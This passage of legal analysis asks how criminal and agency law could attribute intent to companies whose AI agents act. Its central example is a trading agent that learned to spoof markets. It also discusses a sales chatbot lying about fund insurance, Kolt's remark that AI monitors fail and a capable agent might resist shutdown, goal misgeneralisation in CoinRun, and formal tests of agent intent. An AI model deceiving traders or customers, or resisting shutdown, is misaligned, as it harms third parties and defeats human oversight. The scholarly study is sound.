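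Suppose an engineer at the futures firm knows that the trading agent's only goal is profit, a compliance officer knows that it cancels nearly all its large orders, and the trader knows that his small orders keep filling at good prices. Under the First Circuit's approach, the firm knows all three facts, and anyone who put them together would suspect spoofing. But none of the three people intended to cancel an order, so combining their states of mind does not give the firm that intent.

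### From the directing mind to the senior manager

English judges attributed a crime to a company only if the offender was its "directing mind and will". In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1972), the House of Lords held that a branch manager whose shop had overcharged for washing powder was not Tesco's directing mind. The test protected large companies most, since their executives answer to boards and committees. Dechert's *Beyond the Directing Mind* (2026) cites a 2018 case in which judges refused to attribute executives' conduct to Barclays because those executives could not act independently of the board.

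Parliament widened the test in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, which made a company guilty of fraud, bribery and certain other economic crimes if a senior manager committed them while acting within his actual or apparent authority. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 replaced that provision on June 29, 2026, and extended the rule to every criminal offense in the United Kingdom. The older directing-mind test still applies as well.

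Senior managers are people who, whatever their job title, play a significant role in running all or a substantial part of the company's activities, or in deciding how they are run. Dechert suggests that a chief data officer in Singapore who sets policy for a whole group might qualify. In *Beyond Economic Crime*, Morrison Foerster expects litigation over the terms "senior manager" and "apparent authority". Prosecutors need not show that the manager meant to benefit the company, and Osborne Clarke notes that a company can be liable even if it is the victim of its manager's crime.

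The statutory definition of a senior manager begins with the words "an individual". An AI agent that moved capital between trading desks and set each desk's limits might therefore meet the rest of the definition and still not be a senior manager. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* does address AI, letting ministers impose duties on AI services to reduce the risk that people use them to commit certain crimes, but the Act's rule on whose crimes become the company's covers only human beings.

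### Where the chain stops for the trading agent

The American rule's scope and benefit requirements would be easy to meet for the agent that taught itself to spoof, because the firm used the agent to place orders and kept the profit. But the rule also requires an employee to have committed the offense, and no employee intended the cancellations.

Section 250 does not make the firm liable either, for the same reason. The firm's head of trading may well be a senior manager, and she had the authority to deploy the agent, but she committed no offense that the Act could attribute to the firm. The closest UK offense, creating a misleading impression of a market under the Financial Services Act 2012, also requires an intent to create the impression.

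| Who intended the deceptive orders? | U.S. firm | UK firm under section 250 |
|---|---|---|
| The head of trading | Guilty | Guilty |
| A junior trader who wanted to raise the firm's profits | Guilty | Not guilty, unless a senior manager also committed the offense |
| Nobody, but several employees each knew part of the pattern | Has knowledge, but no intent | Not guilty |
| Nobody, and nobody knew | Not guilty | Not guilty |

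The two systems differ most in the junior trader's case. Even there, a UK firm might commit the separate offense of failing to prevent fraud, though having reasonable safeguards is a defense. The American rule covers far more people than section 250, but it still requires at least one of them to have had the intent.

### Treating the agent's decisions as the company's

In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), Mihailis Diamantis, who teaches law and philosophy at the University of Iowa, tries to attribute intent to a company when no human is guilty. He starts from the thesis in the philosophy of mind that a person's mind includes any outside aid that sufficiently assists thought, such as a rolodex or a calculator. He argues that the law must sometimes treat companies as if they "know" what is on their servers and "intend" what their automated systems decide.

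In a summary for Oxford Law Blogs, Diamantis proposed that a company whose algorithms do employees' jobs should have the same mental states, in law, as a company whose employees behave in the same pattern. If human traders at a second futures firm placed and canceled orders in the same pattern as the AI agent, a jury could infer their intent from the records, and respondeat superior would attribute that intent to their employer. Diamantis would treat the first firm as having the same intent, so jurors would not have to decide whether software can intend anything.

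A company has to have done something before anyone can ask what it intended. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) discusses a 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The human monitor in the car was not driving, and the software that was driving is not a person. Diamantis argues that lawyers had overlooked Uber, a legal person that was in control. He finds it too broad to attribute an algorithm's conduct to any company that controls it, or to any company that benefits from it, so his "beneficial-control" test requires both.

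The futures firm meets this test easily because it can limit the agent's orders or switch the agent off, and it keeps the profits. The exchange earns fees on the trades but does not control the agent, so it would not be responsible. The agent's developer is a harder case because it trained the agent, may still send out updates, and collects license fees. It and the futures firm might both be responsible for the same orders. To convict the futures firm of spoofing, a prosecutor would need both the 2021 article's test to attribute the orders to the firm and the 2020 article's test to establish intent.

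In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis (2022) recasts control and benefit as a test for employment. If a company has substantial control over an algorithm and benefits substantially from it, he would hold the company liable as if the algorithm were a human employee. Prosecutors could then use rules they already know. But calling the trading agent an employee doesn't establish what it intended, and the order records are again the obvious place to look for evidence of its intent.

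Diamantis (2023), in *Vicarious Liability for AI*, is more cautious. He sets out criteria for any rule that makes one party answer for an algorithm, but does not propose a new test. The criteria include good outcomes, a realistic chance of adoption and support for explainable software, and he concludes that most available models fail them. His curriculum vitae (Diamantis, 2026) lists a later article, *Reasonable AI: A Negligence Standard* (2025). A negligence standard might suit a car crash, but it would not close the gap for spoofing or fraud, which require more than negligence.

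### Objections to blaming the company

If the law attributes an agent's conduct and apparent purpose to its owner, a company can commit the crime however careful it was. Suppose two firms buy the same agent, and it starts spoofing at both. The first firm tested it for manipulation, set an alarm on cancelled orders and shuts it down after forty minutes. Under this rule, that firm has committed the crime just as a second firm that lets the agent run for a month has.

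One reply is that the same is true with human employees, as the Hilton case shows. *Section 250* (Hargreaves, 2026) makes a similar point about UK companies, which are now exposed to liability however good their compliance is. Another reply is that Diamantis looks for patterns, so a firm that stops its agent early leaves less evidence of one. Stopping early helps less in fast markets, because an agent working at the speed of Michael Coscia's software could have placed 3,600 rounds of decoy orders in forty minutes.

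A careful firm may also receive leniency. According to Dechert, UK prosecutors must consider whether a case is in the public interest, and judges sentence a company more leniently if the offender breached its controls. But this leniency depends on the prosecutor or judge, and the firm has no right to an acquittal on these grounds.

An agent that tells one lie to one investor leaves no pattern from which to infer intent. Juries do convict people of single frauds, but they have evidence of what the person knew, said and stood to gain. With an agent, investigators could instead restore it to the same starting point, run it a thousand times and count the lies, but only if the firm had kept that version of the model and a record of its inputs.

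Patterns can also make an innocent firm look guilty. If a programmer's mistake causes billing software to round every invoice up, the firm gains a little each time. Clerks who did this by hand would seem to be stealing. A court that mechanically compared the software to those clerks would find that the firm intended to overcharge, though the only human failing was carelessness.

Many scholars think respondeat superior already reaches too far. Silver lists complaints that the rule punishes companies for what rogue employees do, can miss a crime when no particular employee clearly committed it, and may punish too harshly. His own objection is that a criminal defendant must be able to answer for an act by giving the reasons for it. If an employee blackmails an official to win a contract, her firm may understand the pressures on her, but it has no authority to say why she chose blackmail.

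Diamantis has also broadly criticized respondeat superior, as a footnote in *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct*, a version of his summary published by NYU, points out. He defends parity, meaning that a company should not escape liability by replacing employees with algorithms. That argument would still hold if legislators narrowed the doctrine, as long as they narrowed it for both employees and algorithms.

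Silver's objection may have less force when an AI agent acts than when an employee does. The firm cannot speak for the blackmailer because her reasons are her own. If an agent has no reasons of its own, the firm is not speaking for anyone else. But if it answered honestly, the firm would then have to say that nobody had a reason for the decoy orders, which is an odd basis for punishing it as a deliberate wrongdoer.

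Brady argues in *Beyond Respondeat Superior* that an AI system is unlike an employee, who may depart from the company's plans, because the system's conduct is inseparable from what the company designed. She would therefore count AI as part of the company's collective knowledge. Her argument fits a bank that built its own system better than a futures firm that bought one. Courts have also mostly confined the collective knowledge doctrine to proving knowledge, so extending it to AI would still not establish an intent to cancel orders.

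### Putting a number on what a company knows

If companies "know" some of what is on their servers, courts need a way to decide which parts. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes a formula based on how quickly and reliably a company could establish a fact with the systems it has. Each available method, such as a database search followed by a check, gets a score between 0 and 1:

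score = (1 − *e*) / (1 + *T*/*τ*)

Here *T* is the time the method is expected to take, *τ* is a reference time that depends on the context, and *e* is the overall chance of error. The company's score for a fact is the score of its best method. If that score reaches a threshold, the law would treat the company as knowing the fact.

To find *e*, Perrier multiplies the chances that each stage (retrieving documents, generating an answer and verifying it) goes right, then subtracts the result from 1. This assumes that errors at different stages are independent. He also wants companies to use cautious error rates. A company that saw errors in 5% of 1,000 test cases would have to assume a true rate of nearly 9% to be 95% confident that it wasn't understating it, according to one of the standard bounds he cites.

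He then matches the scores to legal categories:

- Actual knowledge: the company ran a method that scores highly.
- Constructive knowledge, meaning what it ought to have known: such a method was available, but the company did not use it.
- Wilful blindness: the company suspected the fact and deliberately avoided a cheap, reliable test.
- Recklessness: it relied on a method despite clear evidence that the method was unreliable, or without validating it at all.
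- Negligence: its systems could establish too few of the facts that matter legally.

Suppose the futures firm could check its order log for spoofing in 30 seconds, with a 98% chance of retrieving the right records and a 95% chance of reading them correctly. Its score is 0.85 if the reference time is five minutes and 0.23 if it is ten seconds. Perrier uses a threshold of 0.7 in his simulations, so whether the firm counts as knowing about the spoofing depends on the reference time, which no court or regulator has set.

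His own simulation shows how much this matters. He wrote 62 company documents, some of which were incriminating but used euphemisms such as "market harmony" for price-fixing. One imaginary company searched them by keyword, and another used a semantic search and had a language model check the results. The keyword search missed the documents it needed in two of four tasks. In the other two, it found them in about six seconds but scored only 0.62 and 0.63. These scores imply a reference time of ten seconds, but a judge is unlikely to excuse a company because it needed six seconds to find the evidence.

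The formula also measures a company's access to an answer, regardless of what the answer is, and Perrier confuses the two in one example. A medical device company's reliable monitoring system finds a failure rate of 0.1%, double the permitted level, so the company learns that its claim of safety is false. Perrier writes that the claim therefore gets a low score. By his own formula the score should stay high, because the system is still quick and accurate.

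These problems look fixable, and the proposal could help show how easily a firm could have checked. A trader who says he could not have known about the cancellations is less believable if the firm's software could have shown them to him in seconds. But wilful blindness under *Global-Tech* requires a belief that spoofing was probable, and a high score does not show that anyone believed this. In Perrier's clearest example of wilful blindness, a regulator has warned a financial firm about suspicious transactions, and a senior manager tells staff to run no new checks until the next audit. A jury could convict based on that instruction, without using a formula.

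### What prosecutors ask about AI

American prosecutors already ask companies how they check their AI systems. The Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* guides prosecutors in deciding whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek, and a September 2024 revision added questions about AI. Prosecutors should ask whether the company has assessed the risks of the AI it uses in its business and its compliance work, and how it limits unintended consequences and misuse by insiders. They should also ask what standard of human decision-making it judges the AI against, who is accountable for the AI, and how quickly staff can detect and correct its bad decisions. The department's Antitrust Division added questions about pricing algorithms to its own guidance that November.

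At the futures firm, good answers would include tests for manipulation before launch, a log of every order, and a named person who reads the alerts and can stop the agent. The guidance helps prosecutors decide how to treat a company that appears to have committed an offense, but it does not create liability by itself. If no employee intended to spoof, there may be no offense to charge.

The testing still affects the firm's legal position, because whoever reads the results knows what the tests found. If the head of trading reads that the agent is spoofing and keeps it running, prosecutors could try to attribute her state of mind to the firm under either country's rule.

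## Whether an AI system counts as an agent in law

Respondeat superior belongs to agency law, the rules about people who act for others. If a company sends a buyer to order steel from a mill, the company is the principal, the buyer is its agent and the mill is a third party. American courts often follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of the common-law rules. Under the Restatement, agency exists when a principal agrees that an agent will act on its behalf and under its control, and the agent agrees to do so. Courts could use these rules to attribute what an AI agent does and knows to whoever deployed it, but only if software can be an agent in the legal sense.

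Computer scientists use the word "agent" more loosely than lawyers do. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes a leading AI textbook that defines an agent as "just something that acts", although the textbook adds that computer agents are also expected to operate autonomously and pursue goals. Software can meet that definition without agreeing to anything or owing anyone a duty.

### Authority and loyalty

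An agent has actual authority if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants him to act as he does. He has apparent authority if something the principal has said or done leads a third party to reasonably believe he is authorized. A deal can therefore bind a principal who privately forbade it.

In *Agency Law in Cyberspace* (2006), Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, gives one example in which a company was liable and one in which it was not. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), Edison's company hired singers to perform live beside its recordings. It had told its agent to promise them payment only out of each recital's revenue. He offered them unconditional fees instead, as was normal for recitals, and the company was liable for those fees. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a man used an email address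 at Recovery Express to order scrap railcars, and his check for $115,757.36 bounced. The court held that Recovery Express was not liable, because a company email address does not suggest that its holder may buy railcars for the company.

The agent owes the principal fiduciary duties. He must act loyally for the principal's benefit, stay within his actual authority and follow lawful instructions. He may not take a secret payment from the other side or use the principal's confidential information for himself. He must also make a reasonable effort to report facts the principal would want to know.

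### A program as an instrument

A comment in the Restatement excludes computer programs from being agents and describes them as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Programs are excluded because a legal agent must be a person, meaning an individual or an entity, such as a corporation or government, that can hold rights and owe obligations. DeMott compares software that makes deals on its own to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine.

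It is hard for a user to deny responsibility for what a program does. An employer is not liable for harm an employee causes on a "frolic", a personal excursion outside the job. DeMott argues that a malfunctioning program is not like that employee, even if it fails in a way neither its designer nor its user expected.

Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, finds an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be legal agents, but he notes that the Restatement qualifies its position with "at present". It also cites only one article in support and omits earlier scholarship that disagrees. Legislators could change this by giving AI systems the capacity to hold rights and obligations. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Cullen O'Keefe and several coauthors would impose legal duties directly on AI agents without necessarily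 making them legal persons, which would give the agents obligations but not rights.

### Whose knowledge counts in a fraud case

When an agent knows a fact that matters to his job, the Restatement generally treats the principal as knowing it too, even if the agent never reported it. Lawyers call this imputed knowledge. The rule does not apply when the agent acts against the principal, solely for his own purposes or someone else's, because he is unlikely to report his own betrayal. A principal cannot use this exception against a third party who dealt with it in good faith, or when it knowingly keeps the benefit of what the agent did. The Restatement also makes a principal liable for a fraud that an agent commits through apparent authority, even if the principal gained nothing. These rules mainly govern civil claims.

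Suppose an investment firm puts an AI agent on its website to sell a bond fund. The agent retrieves a document showing that the fund's insurance has lapsed, then tells a customer that the fund is insured. Nobody at the firm knows about the conversation.

If the law treats the agent as an instrument, the false statement is the firm's own, as if the firm had printed it in a brochure. The customer may be able to cancel the purchase or sue for negligence. But to prove fraud, she must show that somebody knew the statement was false, and an instrument has no knowledge of its own. An employee in another department may have known that the insurance had lapsed, but courts have resisted combining what separate people knew into an intent to deceive.

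If the AI system is a legal agent, what it retrieved could count as knowledge relevant to its job, and the law could impute that knowledge to the firm. Having told the system never to discuss insurance would not protect the firm, because the firm put it on its sales page and customers could reasonably trust what it told them. But fraud requires intent as well as knowledge that a statement is false. The rule on apparent authority makes a principal liable for an agent's fraud only if the agent committed fraud, and classifying the system as a legal agent would not establish that it had the required intent.

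Agent status would also make the exception for disloyal agents available. If the software lied to raise the firm's sales, the exception would not apply, because the agent was serving the firm. If it lied to steer customers into a rival's fund that paid its developer a commission, the firm could argue that the agent had acted solely for someone else. The firm would therefore have a stronger defense the further the agent's aims were from the firm's. The protection for good-faith third parties limits this defense, since the deceived customer could still rely on the imputed knowledge. The exception would matter more if the firm sued someone else, such as an auditor who had missed the fraud, and the auditor argued that the firm had known about it.

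### Rulings on chatbots

Courts have begun to decide who is responsible for what a chatbot tells people. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a medical practice liable for misleading commercial statements by the chatbot on its website. The judges rejected the defense that the chatbot was a third party. A Canadian tribunal had reached a similar result against Air Canada in 2024.

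In January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China ruled for the developer of a chatbot that had promised a user 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong and told him to sue. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”*, the court held that AI has no legal status of its own and that, in the circumstances, the chatbot was not the developer's agent, representative or messenger. Its promise was therefore not binding on anyone. Sixth Tone reports that the user had shown no actual harm and that the court thought strict liability could hinder innovation. Gowling WLG notes that neither side appealed.

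The German and Chinese judges both declined to treat a chatbot as a separate legal actor, but only the German court attributed the chatbot's words to the business. This may be because the German medical practice had chosen a chatbot to speak to its own customers, whereas the Chinese developer offered a chatbot that invented a promise nobody had asked it to make. The instrument rule attributes a program's acts to "the person who uses it", which is less helpful in the Chinese case because that person could be either the developer, who runs the chatbot, or the customer, who types the questions.

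These disputes concerned misinformation rather than fraud, and the courts did not have to decide whether a business knows what its software has retrieved. The Hangzhou ruling may not settle the law in China. Zhao reports in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the Supreme People's Court issued 24 provisions on such disputes in September 2026, after Chinese courts had sometimes reached different outcomes.

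### Risky agents without intentions

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, worry that requiring intent could "immunize the use of AI programs from liability". Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, accept that current AI agents do not have intentions in the way that people do. They propose two ways around the problem:

- Courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.
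- Where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a person, courts would ask instead whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program had acted reasonably.

The proposal would keep any stricter standard the law already sets. For example, a company that acts as a fiduciary and uses software to manage clients' money would still owe those clients the highest care.

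They justify the change by arguing that the best reason for the law to consider subjective states of mind is to protect human liberty. If people could be liable for saying something that a reasonable person would find threatening or know to be false, some would be afraid to say lawful things. This reason does not apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence.

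Ayres and Balkin's main example is defamation. An American public figure who sues a journalist must prove that the journalist knew a story was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If a language model generates a false list of that person's crimes, no such state of mind exists. Ayres and Balkin would treat the model as a defectively designed product and ask whether its developers took reasonable care in choosing training data, testing the model and filtering its output. This is a sensible way to decide who should pay compensation, because the mistake harms the victim no less when a machine makes it, and the developer is usually better placed to prevent it.

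Ayres and Balkin want nobody to owe less care after replacing a human agent with an AI agent, but their approach does not always achieve this. If a human salesman lies about the bond fund's insurance, the investment firm is liable however well it trained him. If an AI agent tells the same lie and the test is whether the firm acted reasonably, a firm that tested the agent well is not liable. Strict liability would remove this advantage. Ayres and Balkin list it among the standards a court might use, but they do not work out which standard should apply to fraud.

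Their presumption also depends on what counts as foreseeable. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI about personal injury claims, argues that developers should not escape negligence liability merely because a harm happened in a novel or obscure way. By that reasoning, a firm that sets an agent to sell funds could foresee false claims about them without predicting the particular lie about insurance. The presumption is harder to apply to spoofing. Misleading other traders is a consequence of placing a decoy order, but cancelling the order is a later act by the agent, and a presumption about consequences does not clearly establish an intent to cancel.

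### When the penalty is prison

An AI program cannot go to prison, so any prison sentence would fall on a person. That person has liberty to lose, and fear of prosecution could deter her from building or using lawful software. The argument that programs cannot be chilled therefore does not justify lowering the standard for her. Ayres and Balkin use *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a criminal case, to explain why subjective standards protect speech. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to show that a man who sent threatening messages had some awareness of how threatening they were, and that recklessness was enough.

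Outside free speech, American criminal law also presumes that a crime requires a guilty mind. Johnson (2013) notes that only a clear expression of legislative intent can overcome this presumption, which comes from *Morissette*. Legislators could write a clear exception for AI agents, and carelessness is already sometimes a crime, as in negligent homicide. Finkelstein opposes criminal liability for negligence, arguing that defendants should be liable only if they were aware of what they were doing or risking. She acknowledges that the prevailing view is against her.

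Even people who accept prison for a careless killing may object to imprisoning a trader for failing to test his AI agent. If reasonableness replaced intent in the spoofing statute, that trader would face the same maximum sentence as Michael Coscia, who asked for decoy orders. The conviction would also be misleading, since "spoofer" and "fraudster" describe people who set out to deceive.

Presuming intent causes another problem, because under *United States Gypsum* a judge may not require jurors to presume it. A statute might avoid this by presuming only that the program had the intent, but a prosecutor would still need a reason to punish a human for the program's intent. The proposal is easier to defend for civil penalties and corporate fines, where nobody goes to prison.

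### Where agency law's usual remedies fail

Kolt uses agency law to describe the problems with AI agents but does not argue that courts should apply it to them directly. He imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves out which products the agent may sell, whom it may target and how it may advertise. A human agent would have to infer what the principal reasonably wanted and sometimes ask. An AI agent must also interpret the instruction, and profit is much easier to measure than the honesty of the agent's advertisements.

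The user is also likely to know less than the agent about how it is making money. A human agent would have a duty to disclose material facts, but Kolt points out that researchers still cannot reliably establish what an AI agent "knows" or whether it reports that accurately. The same problem affects imputed knowledge. In the bond fund example, the log records that the agent retrieved the document about the insurance. If the agent had instead absorbed the fact during training, a court would find it much harder to say that the agent knew it.

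An agent's duty of loyalty only partly addresses fraud, because the agent owes it to the principal and the victim is usually a third party. An AI agent that was perfectly loyal to a dishonest seller would lie to customers whenever lying was profitable. Kolt therefore argues that AI agents should serve wider social interests as well as their users. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that computer science has given too little attention to both loyalty and third parties.

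Principals usually control human agents with incentives, monitoring and punishment, and Kolt doubts that any of these will work well on AI agents:

- Incentives such as profit shares rely on self-interest, which an AI agent may not have. Giving it an interest in its own money would create the conflicts that agency law tries to prevent.
- Monitoring by people is too slow for agents that work at superhuman speed, and AI monitors can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch.
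- Punishment does not deter software that values neither money nor freedom. Shutting an agent down may be costly, and a capable agent might resist it.

He adds that harm from AI agents often results from incompetence rather than bad motives. That is true of a chatbot that misstates a refund policy, but less so of an agent that spoofs because spoofing makes money. Incentives also somewhat affect AI systems, because developers reward and penalize behavior during training, but when a firm buys a finished agent, someone else has already chosen those rewards.

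Applying agency law directly could make matters worse. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who notes that a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control the principal has, so operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate". Kolt would instead base liability on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. He considers the Restatement's rule that a principal is liable for negligently selecting, training or supervising an agent a better model. Such a rule would encourage operators to control their AI systems, but it would cover only negligence.

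### Developers as shadow principals

Agency law assumes that a principal directs the agent, but an AI agent's developer shapes its behavior before any user instructs it. *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (Lee, 2025) calls developers "shadow principals" because they have persistent, extensive and hidden influence over an agent that supposedly acts for its user. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) used the phrase a few months earlier for a wider group that includes platforms and advertisers.

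The Regulatory Review gives the example of a shopping agent whose developer configures it, through instructions the user never sees, to favor retailers that share revenue. A human agent who served two principals in one deal would have to tell each about the other. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) found that AI agents have no requirement or standard way to disclose such conflicts.

Lee argues that current agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with developers in this position, and she would adapt its existing duties, including loyalty, rather than abandon it. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl put more weight on engineering. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of their 2026 article, they want developers to build agents that explain their plans before acting, so that users can catch problems. These explanations would help honest users prevent fraud and make it harder for dishonest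 users to claim they didn't know what the agent would do.

Another approach is to treat the company that supplies the software, rather than the software itself, as the customer's legal agent. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) discusses this possibility for AI agents that make purchases. A company is a legal person, so the Restatement's objection to programs doesn't apply. The supplier's knowledge could then be imputed to the customer. If the supplier's tests had shown that its AI sales agent lied to close deals, a court might treat the investment firm that rented it as knowing this too, even though nobody there had seen the results.

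Treating an AI system as an agent in law is difficult because a principal must have the right to control its agent. DeMott describes *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), in which a sponsor gave $8,000 to a website's operator but had no right to decide what he published. The judges held that the sponsor was not his principal. A firm that rents an AI agent can choose its tasks but rarely has the right to decide how the developer trains or tests the model.

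## Theories of intent that could apply to an AI system

Even if courts classified an AI system as a legal agent, they would still have to decide whether it meant to deceive anyone. In the trading case, a court would have to determine why the agent placed the decoy orders. If it placed them because of the false impression they would give, it meant to deceive. A court could try to answer the question of intent without deciding whether software is conscious or whom to punish.

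Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, distinguish status, which concerns personhood and rights, from attribution, which concerns whose acts and intentions have legal consequences. Courts attribute intent to companies without assuming they are conscious. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, says that intent may not require a human brain, since New Caledonian crows make hooks to fetch food and have made them out of wire.

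### If the price had moved anyway

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test of intent that builds on *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). Under this test, an agent intended an outcome if it would have had no reason to prefer the act it chose had that outcome been guaranteed. The paper gives the example of Alice, who waters her plants to make them grow and would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

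In symbols, let *a* be the act that the agent chose, *a′* an alternative, and *o* an outcome of *a*. The agent intended *o* if

EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, with *o* guaranteed)

EU stands for expected utility, the value to the agent of an act's possible results, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. Sometimes the inequality holds only when several outcomes are guaranteed together. The agent then intended all of them, if the set contains no unnecessary outcomes.

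Suppose the trading agent places a large order with an expected cost of 1, mainly from the risk that somebody trades against it, and an expected gain of 10 from moving the price.

| | Price moves only because of the large order | Price moves anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Agent places the large order | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Agent does not place it | 0 | 10 |

In the ordinary market, the agent places the order because its payoff is 9 with the order and 0 without it. If the price were guaranteed to move anyway, the order would only add a cost, and the agent would do better without it. The agent therefore intended to move the price.

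A pension fund, by contrast, might order 2,000 contracts because it wants to own them. Owning them is worth 12 to the fund, and the price rise caused by its order costs it 2. If the price were going to rise anyway, the fund would still place the order, because it would gain 10 by buying and nothing by staying out, so the price rise is a side effect. The test distinguishes the two orders even though they might look identical on the exchange's screen.

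The test still works when the agent has a second motive. Suppose the trading agent's large order also reveals information about rival traders worth 3, so that placing it is worth 12. If only the price move were guaranteed without the order, not placing it would be worth 10, and the agent would still place it. If both benefits were guaranteed, not placing it would be worth 13, and the agent would not place it. Under the test, the agent therefore intended both the price move and the information.

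An agent might intend to move a price without intending to deceive anyone, however. The large order works by misleading other traders about demand, and the agent would not need it if they were going to be misled anyway. This suggests that the agent intended to mislead them as a means to its end, but the test uses the agent's own beliefs about what causes what. If the agent has learned only that large buy orders lead to better selling prices, it might intend only the price move. Both papers discuss a similar example, in which Louis is on his way to murder his uncle when he loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but did not intend that death. To find that the trading agent meant to deceive, a court would need evidence that it represented, in some form, what other traders would believe.

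### Choosing the alternatives and the outcomes

Whoever applies the test must choose which alternatives to consider. Suppose the only alternative is another form of manipulation, which costs 2 and moves the price just as far. Even if the price move were guaranteed, the agent would still choose the decoy order, worth 9, over the alternative, worth 8, so it seems not to have intended the move. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that doing nothing is often the natural comparison, and it clearly is for the trading agent.

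Whether an agent intended a result also depends on how the model defines outcomes. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it. If hitting the man and killing him count as separate outcomes, the person who diverts the trolley intended only to hit him, but if they count as one outcome, that person also intended his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model in this way.

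Lawyers could exploit the choice of how to describe an outcome. If a trading agent gains 10 at other traders' expense, a prosecutor could describe the gain and the loss as one transfer of money that the agent intended. The defense could describe the loss as a separate outcome that gave the agent no reason to act.

Ward and colleagues fixed a different problem with the 2018 definition, under which an agent intends only the best result it thinks possible. If news the agent could not influence sometimes moved the price and produced a gain of 30, the agent would count as intending that windfall but not the ordinary gain of 10 from its decoys. The 2024 definition excludes the windfall because it guarantees the outcome only in circumstances where the outcome depended on the agent's own act.

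### Near-certain harm and planned cancellations

The definitions from 2018 and 2024 cover only what an agent is trying to achieve. Criminal law sometimes goes further, and Ashton takes his definitions from it:

- **Direct intent:** the agent could have acted otherwise, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its act could cause it, and aimed at it. Necessary steps toward an intended result count as well.
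- **Oblique intent:** the agent thought a side effect almost certain to follow, either from its act or from the result it intended.
- **Ulterior intent:** the agent is already committed to acting in a certain way if particular circumstances arise later, and would then intend the result.

Oblique intent covers a man who puts an unreliable bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He gains nothing from the passengers' deaths, so he does not intend them under the 2018 or 2024 definition. But if the bomb works, they will almost certainly die, so under Ashton's definition he obliquely intends to kill them, however unlikely the bomb is to explode. The trading agent obliquely intended other traders' losses if it foresaw that the price move would almost certainly cause them.

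Ulterior intent is the closest match for spoofing, because the statute requires that the trader intend to cancel the order when placing it. Michael Coscia's cancellation rules were a prior commitment to cancel. A trained agent that has stopped learning is arguably committed in the same way, because its policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) is already fixed.

The test with a guaranteed outcome can reach the same result when applied to the whole policy, as Ward and colleagues do. Suppose that leaving the large order open would raise its expected cost from 1 to 20. Placing and cancelling it is worth 9, while placing it and leaving it open is worth −10. If something else were certain to remove the order in time, placing it without cancelling would also be worth 9, and the agent would have no reason to cancel. Under this test, the agent therefore intended the cancellation.

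One part of Ashton's definition of direct intent is too broad. He would infer that an agent aimed at a foreseeable result if some alternative was less likely to cause it. The pension fund could have placed a smaller order, which would have been less likely to raise the price, so the fund would count as having aimed at the rise. Ashton sees a related danger in using the definition to control an AI system, because a very safe autonomous vehicle might never leave the garage.

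### Goals that nobody wrote down

A court will not find the numbers 1 and 10 written inside a trained neural network. The developer chooses what to reward during training, but the network may learn to pursue something else that happened to earn the same reward.

Ward and colleagues therefore offer a purely behavioral version of the test. An investigator changes the environment so that the outcome will happen anyway, then checks whether the agent acts differently. They apply this to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far end of each level, so an agent seeking the coin and an agent seeking the end of the level would play in much the same way. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained only on normal levels, it still headed for the end, so getting the coin had not been its goal. Another agent, trained with coins in many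 places, did change course.

Investigators could test the trading agent in a simulated market where the price rises without its help. If it stopped placing large buy orders there, that would be evidence that it had been using them to move the price.

The behavioral test is guaranteed to match the original definition only for an ideal agent, which finds the best policy in every altered environment and changes its policy only when it gains from the change. Real systems fall short of this. For example, OpenAI's 2023 language model GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach him to make C-4 when it translated the instructions.

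Ward and colleagues give two possible explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user mentioned the explosive C-4, in which case it did not intend to teach him. Or it may have recognized their purpose from the start, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, it may have intended to teach him.

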